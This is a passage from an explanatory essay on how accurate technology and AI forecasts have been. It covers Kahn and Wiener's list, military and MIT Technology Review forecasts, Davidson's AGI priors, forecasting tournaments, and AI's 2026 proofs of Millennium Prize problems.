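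The amount of custom construction needed comes closest to separating the fast technologies from the slow ones. All four fast technologies needed little, and most of the slow ones needed a lot. Graphene is the clearest exception. Wind turbines also partly contradict the pattern. They need some adaptation to each site and still became much cheaper, though partly because manufacturers built them around standard platforms.

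### Explanations chosen with hindsight

A near-perfect match among ten cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If someone filled in seven yes-or-no features for these ten cases by tossing a coin, there would be a 14% chance that at least one feature separated the fast cases from the slow ones with no more than one mistake. With 20 features, the chance would be 35%. People who compare famous technologies also already know which ones succeeded, so they can look for features that fit and settle doubtful entries in favor of their theory.

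The choice of cases causes a similar problem, because solar cells became famous partly for beating the forecasts and fusion partly for falling short of them. Biomass power also has a known mechanism, paying users and lighter regulation than medicine, but its costs stayed high and few people cite it in arguments about AI. Wilson and colleagues have stronger evidence that unit size matters because they measured it across many technologies, including little-known ones.

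The best test is a prediction made before the outcome is known. Small modular reactors allow one, because their developers want to build much of each plant in a factory and repeat the same design many times. Schmidt says that in an ideal world such reactors would make nuclear power less complex and less customized, and so better placed to become cheaper with experience. If developers build dozens of identical reactors and each still costs as much as the first, unit size and standardization matter less than the success of solar cells suggests.

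## How often technology forecasts come true, by field

Chlorella, graphene and fusion are familiar examples in arguments about forecasting because they disappointed people, so a list of such cases can't show how often forecasts fail. Suppose 80% of forecasts come true in one field and 10% in another, and a writer collects the ten best-known failures from each. Both lists will have a failure rate of 100%, and a reader could not tell from them which field had the better record.

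Lists of failed forecasts and lists of successful ones both have selection bias, because the cases were chosen based on how they turned out. To estimate a base rate, a researcher has to select forecasts without regard to their outcomes, such as by taking every prediction in a particular book, and then grade all of them. Few people have done this for technology.

### Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000

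In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright published grades for the whole list in 2002. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that Albright's eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that looked absurd in hindsight. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if it averaged 2 or lower.

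About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defense and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, against less than about 50% in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computers and communications equipment were already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Forecasts of human hibernation, for example, had no such trend to build on.

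Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, with odds that imply a chance of up to 83% for each, so they must have thought the main 100 were more likely than that. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, but he concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Halving their stated confidence would have been about right on average, though too pessimistic about computers and too optimistic about hibernation.

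The main weakness of this result is that the forecasts were vaguely worded. One was "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the experts differed greatly on how many of the 100 forecasts had come true. Muehlhauser also points out that there is no baseline because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. Some may have been easy to predict. Engineers had already built lasers by then, and Kahn and Wiener earned one of their best ratings for predicting that lasers would have many uses.

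### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, searched for forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They took 81 statements from works by five authors, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. At least four of ten senior Army scientists then scored each statement from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A statement counted as fully correct if the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use somewhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it widely.

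The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about collecting, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If scores of 0.5 or higher count as successes, 95% of the information forecasts and 70% of the physical ones succeeded. If only scores above 0.5 count, 84% and 63% did. Chance alone would rarely produce either gap.

Contradictory forecasts explain part of the gap. One author predicted that aircraft would carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another predicted that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons. Two forecasts on the list about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the physical group had to contain at least two misses. Excluding those two misses would raise the group's average only to about 0.68, which leaves most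 of the gap.

As with Kahn and Wiener's list, vague wording was the main problem. Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements, but the scientists still had to guess what features a forecaster had in mind, and may have guessed differently from each other. Kott and Perconti settled the scientists' disagreements themselves. They also removed the forecasters' qualifications, so "possible if research goes well" became a flat prediction, which probably made the forecasts look worse. The scientists scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline, which could also have lowered the result.

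Using a more generous measure, Kott and Perconti also judged that 89% of the statements pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still attracting money. Homi Bhabha's forecast of fusion power by 1975 would meet that standard, even though it was wrong.

### *MIT Technology Review*'s breakthroughs

In 2001, and every year since 2003, *MIT Technology Review* has named ten technologies that it expects will soon have a profound effect on the economy and daily life. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up annual sales for the 40 technologies named from 2001 to 2005, mostly using 2015 figures, and counted sales of more than $10 billion as a success.

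Four technologies passed: data mining, biometrics, distributed storage and the computer control of power grids. Eight had sales of between $1 billion and $10 billion, and another 21 had less than $1 billion, including 14 with less than $100 million. Funk excluded the other seven, such as "enviromatics" and "untangling code", because he found no market data for them and concluded that the terms were too vague or broad. The success rate was 10% for the full list and 12% for the technologies he could grade.

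Sales are an imperfect measure of a technology's effect. Funk sometimes searched for a broader term than the magazine had used, such as "big data" for data mining, which made a technology more likely to count as a success. But free services don't add to sales, however many people use them. One of the seven exclusions was "universal translation", which many people now have on their phones for free.

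Some of the forecasts counted as failures were also just late. In 2001 the magazine chose natural language processing, computers' handling of ordinary language, and Funk found a market of $1–5 billion. Chatbots built on language models now bring in far more than $10 billion a year. On the scale used for fusion and gene therapy, that forecast would now be graded "late" instead of "not reached".

Funk also lists eight technologies that the magazine missed, including smartphones, which had $400 billion in sales in 2015, and cloud computing, which had $175 billion. These examples show that a technology's absence from the magazine's lists was little reason to doubt it. They can't be used to estimate what share of important technologies the magazine overlooked, because Funk found them in the business press after they had succeeded.

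The editors consulted university researchers, and Funk argues that this steered them toward research fields, such as metabolomics and glycomics, and away from products. He notes that the four successes and the eight missed technologies all benefited from cheaper chips or faster internet connections. He found this pattern after seeing the results, but it matches Albright's explanation of why computing forecasts succeeded.

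### How the grading rule changes the score

Kott and Perconti describe another collection of forecasts, by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026.

| Collection | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate or average score |
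|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list | 100 | 33 | Average rating of 2 or better | 45% |
| Military forecasts | 81 | 20–29 | A working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| *MIT Technology Review*'s picks | 40 | 10–14 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years | – | 1–10 | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer forecasts | – | 11 or more | Event close to the predicted date | 14% |

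The military writers' forecasts counted as correct if a system worked, which is close to a demonstration, while the magazine editors' forecasts counted only if the technology came close to wide use. The military writers therefore did not necessarily forecast better. Funk calls the magazine's record greatly inferior to Kahn and Wiener's, but he judged the magazine's forecasts by sales, whereas experts judged Kahn and Wiener's. Many of the Kahn and Wiener forecasts rated accurate might have failed the sales test.

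Comparing fields within one collection is safer than comparing one collection with another, because the same people applied the same rule to every forecast. The higher success rate of information technology forecasts is therefore a more reliable finding than any of the overall rates. It appears in both Albright's grades and Kott and Perconti's, although the forecasters, graders and deadlines were different.

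The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions look much more accurate under lenient grading. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. But on the list Diamandis cited, only 4 of the 59 predictions clear enough to grade (7%) came true as written. The successes were mostly safe predictions, such as the wide use of cochlear implants by 2019. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, but that prediction failed completely.

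Forecasters can also raise their success rate by predicting less change. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all of his first 23 public bets, largely by betting against other people's dramatic claims. That record is good evidence of judgment but would be a poor base rate for forecasts of major change.

Graders can disagree about whether the same forecast came true. The National Science Foundation declared its trillion-dollar nanotechnology forecast a success, but Funk presented it as hype in a 2019 essay because the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes was far below $5 billion.

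### Who gains from an overconfident forecast

Funk also explains why so many public forecasts are too optimistic. Consultants win clients by persuading them that new technology has made their strategies obsolete, and there are five times as many consultants as in 1970. University press offices often imply that a product is close when the researchers know it is years or decades away. Technology websites earn money from page views, and enthusiastic stories attract readers. Business schools' entrepreneurship programs, which grew in number from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 by 2014, recruit students by telling them that opportunities are everywhere.

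These forecasters benefit as soon as they make a prediction and lose little if it fails ten years later. Funk therefore wants academics and journalists to grade old forecasts regularly, since research has found that people predict more accurately when they have to answer for the results.

As with cultured meat, these incentives are a reason to discount a promoter's date, but they don't show which technologies will fail, because promoters also praise the ones that succeed. Funk's own skepticism shows how hard it is to tell. In 2019 he cited Tesla's losses as a reason to doubt high expectations for electric cars, and Tesla made its first annual profit the following year. He also wrote that the record of big data was a reason for pessimism about the economics of AI. AI companies have since reached sales of tens of billions of dollars a year, though the largest still lose money.

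### From a reference class to a probability

Success rates like Albright's apply to forecasts with many comparable predecessors, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) has none. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He uses past research efforts, but no judgment about how close researchers are to AGI, to estimate the chance that someone will develop it by the end of 2036.

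Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening on the next one. Counting each year since 1956, when AI research began, as a trial gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of achieving AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Davidson rejects the rule because ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly.

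He replaces the 50% with a smaller first-year chance, 1/*N*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), so the chance of another failure is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). For the year after that, it is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1). When these fractions are multiplied together for *m* years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from one gives:

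chance of success within *m* more years = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central choice for *N* is 300. By 2021 there had been 65 failed years, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. The chance is therefore 16 / (300 + 65 + 16 − 1) = 16/380, or 4.2%, which matches his report.

The choice of *N* matters most. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 would give 8.9%, and 1 in 1,000 would give 1.5%. Davidson based his choice on four reference classes:

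| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100 | Weakly |
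| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the most informative reference class, Davidson lists 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a 1 in 76 chance of success in the first year. Because he picked efforts that had succeeded, this estimate is biased upward, just as one based on a list of flops would be biased downward. Davidson acknowledges the bias, and his cautious figure is 1 in 300, about a quarter as high, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of work.

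The formula also implies that the long wait for AGI should change a forecast very little. With *N* at 300, the chance of success within the next 16 years would have been 5.1% in 1956 and 4.2% after 65 years of failure. The failures since 1956 are not enough to justify a much lower estimate, which would require a reason to think that AGI was extremely hard to begin with.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the method, called the model useless because there is no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to give one. The choice of time unit doesn't matter much. Counting months instead of years makes *N* about 3,600, *n* 780 and *m* 192, and the answer is still 4.2%. The objection about the probability is harder to answer. Davidson calls his arguments for the first-year chance fairly weak and says that others could reasonably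 differ from him by a factor of three or more.

### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting one trial each time the total research ever done on AI grew by 1%. The number of researchers in the United States had grown by about 4.3% a year, while he estimated that AI research grew by about 11% a year. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field.

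On this scale, about 161 typical years had passed without success by 2021, and about 40 lay ahead. The formula gives 40 / (300 + 161 + 40 − 1), or 8%, nearly twice the estimate based on calendar years. Rapid growth adds both past failures and future trials, but when *N* is 300, the extra trials affect the estimate more.

Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to train a single AI system. To compare these increases with growth in research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and the total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treated five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research.

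The estimate then depends on future spending. The chance of AGI would be 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson raised his central figure for computing power to 15% after adding estimates based on the computation in a human brain and in evolution. Some of these count fewer past failures because they start only when computers became roughly powerful enough. Combining all three measures, and allowing for a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%. Other assumptions he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

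### What has happened to the inputs since 2021

The lower spending assumption is already out of date. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so by then a company had passed the figure assumed for 2036. The 7% estimate was therefore based on too little computing power.

Two other inputs have become less suitable. Davidson estimated the growth of research from the number of published papers, but papers are a poorer measure of research effort now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The annual rate of 1 in 170 for conjectures comes from a period when human mathematicians did nearly all the work. AI has since solved many open problems, including some of the most famous, but Davidson gave this reference class the least weight.

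The estimate based on calendar years has moved in the opposite direction. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, 71 years will have passed without it and ten will remain, so the formula gives 10/380, or 2.6%. The estimate has fallen by more than a third during a period when AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had not improved at all, because the formula only takes into account whether AGI has arrived. Davidson lists this among the method's weaknesses and intended his figure as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, such as how capable AI systems have become.

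## AI capability forecasts: from early misses to underestimates

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, and a test score or a solved problem usually settles it within a few years. A deployment forecast predicts how widely people will use a technology or what it will change. Early AI researchers made both kinds, often in the same sentence.

### Forecasts from 1955 to 1972

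The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gave the field of AI its name. In their proposal for it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked for ten people and two months, and expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as using language and forming concepts. People often overstate this as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a largely finished program that proved theorems in elementary logic.

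Simon went much further in November 1957. Speaking for Newell as well, he predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in the same period. In a 1965 book he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Wait ÷ promised wait |
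|---|---|---|---|
| A significant advance in the summer of 1956 (Dartmouth proposal) | A logic program, mostly written earlier | Reached in a smaller form | – |
| Computer chess champion by 1967 (Simon and Newell) | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Late | 4.0 |
| Important new theorem by 1967 (Simon and Newell) | The Robbins conjecture in 1996, or a more famous problem in 2026 | Late | 3.9–6.9 |
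| Any human work by 1985 (Simon) | No | Not reached | At least 3.1 |

Simon also expected that computers would write music of real aesthetic value and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Neither forecast had a clear resolution criterion.

These waits resemble those for fusion power and for the 1975 solar price target. The chess forecast failed because of a kind of scale-up problem. Methods that solved small puzzles in the 1950s had to search far more positions on harder ones. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both sides, has to consider 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Looking ten moves ahead raises that to nearly 3 quadrillion. Deep Blue needed special chips that examined about 200 million positions per second.

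Simon was more optimistic than much of his field, so famous forecasts like his are a poor sample of what experts believed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting computers to reach adult human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States on the same question in 1972, the median answer was about 50 years.

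### The same forecasters on AI and clean energy

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast alone and in teams, and tried to persuade each other. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament is unusually useful here because the same groups made forecasts about AI and about other new technologies.

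The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions settled so far. The percentages in the first four rows below are the probabilities each group gave to the actual result. The other rows show median forecasts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher score than expected |
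| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Higher score than expected |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher score than expected |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

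Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in clean energy. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in every row, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on energy. Discounting all six of the experts' forecasts for hype would have improved the two on energy and worsened the four on AI.

The AI questions were about whether a system could do something once, while the energy questions were about prices and quantities. Engineers had known for decades how to split water with electricity, and small air-capture plants were already running in 2022. The forecasters misjudged how fast companies would build more plants and cut costs. Some of the contrast between the two fields may therefore come from comparing first demonstrations in AI with later milestones in energy.

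The four AI results are also less independent than they look. If they had been unrelated, the chance of all four, on the superforecasters' figures, would have been:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000

If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 500. But better language models drove all four, so a forecaster who didn't foresee them would have missed every result. If the four results always came together, the chance of all of them could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The forecasts were still too low, but four misses with the same cause are not much stronger evidence than one.

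Expertise made little difference to accuracy across the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, although both did far better than members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

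This result agrees with the research on technology costs, where simple curves also did well. But many of the tournament's questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The result also combines all the subjects, so it doesn't show that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI.

### AI Digest's questions for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, invited its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, the research group that analyzed the results, describes them as mostly junior, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. This made them seem more likely to overestimate AI than a cross-section of experts would be.

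For each of the first five questions, forecasters predicted the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, by the end of 2025. The last column shows the improvement the median forecaster expected divided by the actual improvement.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
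| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing a high score that might alarm regulators. The SWE-bench forecast is harder to judge because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting score to 71.7%. Measured from that score, the median forecaster overestimated the improvement by 77%.

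The remaining questions were about risk and AI's place in the world. OpenAI rated the danger from its own models in four areas, and forecasters estimated the chance that each rating would rise.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
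| Risk from persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Risk from models acting autonomously rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Many forecasters doubted that a model could invent a new kind of weapons threat. But OpenAI's rules also allowed a higher rating if a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, a possibility that forecasters underestimated.

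Revenue was nearly double the forecast. Some of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an out-of-date number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to only double or triple, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the true starting figure, tripling would have given $19.2 billion.

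This is an important exception to the idea that AI forecasts are too cautious about abilities and too hopeful about use, because a group of enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay. But revenue is weak evidence of what customers gained, since a company that gains nothing from AI adds as much to the total as one that pays the same and doubles its output. Forecasters also expected the public to worry about technology about three times as much as it did.

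### LEAP and the Millennium Prize problems

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It regularly surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 339 experts in the first three rounds.

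One question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the hardest problems in mathematics, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30% and another quarter put it above 81%.

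The first of these solutions came roughly a year later, on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

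The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula approximates the number of primes below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a tight limit on its error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error there to about 1.1 million. It is equivalent to saying that all the "nontrivial zeros" of a certain function, of which there are infinitely many, lie on one line.

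In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the attempt, Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by mid-October AI had proved a weaker version and human experts had worked through the argument.

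Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he says that he and Claude discovered the proof together. He says he steered the work toward combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline starts on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends 41 days later with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

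The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
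2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false result.

Almost nobody had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled so soon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their predictions, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude also gave a low estimate, 0.05%, when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

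Forecasters could not have predicted the date of the proof by extending a trend, as they can with benchmark scores, because a theorem is either proved or not. Alpöge and Claude reached 100% by using a different argument, not by continuing Claude's advance from 41.6% to 67.2%, which had looked like a trend. Laboratories similarly made DNA sequencing suddenly cheaper by switching to a new kind of machine.

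Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than earlier proofs. When AI solves a famous problem, a skeptic can reasonably ask whether the problem happened to suit AI. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. It was also on LEAP's list of six unsolved problems in the summer of 2025, so nobody chose it with hindsight.

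### Solved problems and unresolved questions

LEAP's experts may still prove right about 2030, because their question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute accepting a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's announcement for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, came seven years after publication. A panel of five mathematicians must also judge that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

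Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for the end of 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", even though AI has solved two of the problems. The answer for 2030 will depend on whether a journal publishes a proof by the end of 2028, early enough for the two years to pass.

The date on which the institute accepts a solution affects the experts' scores, even if the mathematics is the same. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An expert who said 20% for 2030 would score (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, if the institute accepts a solution in December 2030, and 0.04 if it waits until January. Mayland, who said 40%, would score 0.36 or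 0.16.

As forecasts of what AI could do, the 20% estimate was too low, and the 60% estimate for 2040 was reasonable but too cautious about timing. Mayland wondered whether the institute's rules had kept the other forecasts low, but nobody can say how much of the caution was due to the rules rather than to doubts about AI.

A stricter Metaculus (2024) question requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication. The median date was December 2035 when only 17 people had answered. Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies the Riemann proof, and the role of OpenAI's coordinators makes it debatable whether the Navier–Stokes result qualifies.

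Results matched two other LEAP forecasts within weeks. In one, from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, a reader pointed out that 33% meant only five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

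The second forecast was about the length of software tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, as estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The longest was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and the median surveyed expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

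The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. This is a much broader achievement than a test score, so the experts' errors on benchmarks don't show how far off the 2050 forecast might be.

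The first version of the LEAP report gave the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. But the survey had asked experts to predict how panelists would describe the state of AI in 2030, so the figure is a forecast of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after readers pointed out the difference.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, is the best-known detailed forecast of very rapid progress. In it, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and then take over AI research. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025. It found that most of the predicted events were on schedule, but that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the group had predicted a score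 of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 would become about 35, delaying the superhuman programmer by a year to around March 2028. That is about 1.5 times the predicted wait, compared with three or four times for fusion and early AI. But the estimate is based on nine months of data, and the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development. The group also graded its own work, although it published figures that others could check.

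Leaders of AI companies have made bolder claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent AI predictions by September and counted one as a success, the olympiad gold medal. The website collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate has the same selection bias as any list of famous flops. The table applies the five grades used here to some of the leaders' forecasts, most of them collected by the website or by Murphy and colleagues.

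| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk, xAI) | No | Not reached |
| AI writes 90% of code in 2025 (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | A large share at some companies, much less elsewhere | Reached in a smaller form |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | Programmers used them widely, most other workers did not | Reached in a smaller form |
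| A Millennium Prize problem within about 18 months of early 2025 (Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind) | September 2026, by OpenAI | Late, by a few months at most |
| AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 (Amodei) | – | Not yet due |
| AGI by January 2029 (Altman) | – | Not yet due |

Hassabis deserves partial credit, because he was talking about his own company and said only that it might be that close. Still, his estimate was far better than the LEAP median. Mayland had considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, then given the estimate more weight than any other evidence. This is why Mayland's 40% for 2030 was twice the typical forecast.

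The leaders' most accurate forecast was about a specific kind of problem whose answer outsiders could check, while their least accurate were about general intelligence or changes across the economy. Six forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, but the military and computing forecasts from earlier decades were also more accurate when they needed only a working system to come true.

Skeptics have also had to correct themselves. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a leading journal, and he has since conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Forecasters can also overreact. In the week after the Riemann proof, the odds on a prediction market that P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but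 that the jump was too large.

### What a test score leaves out

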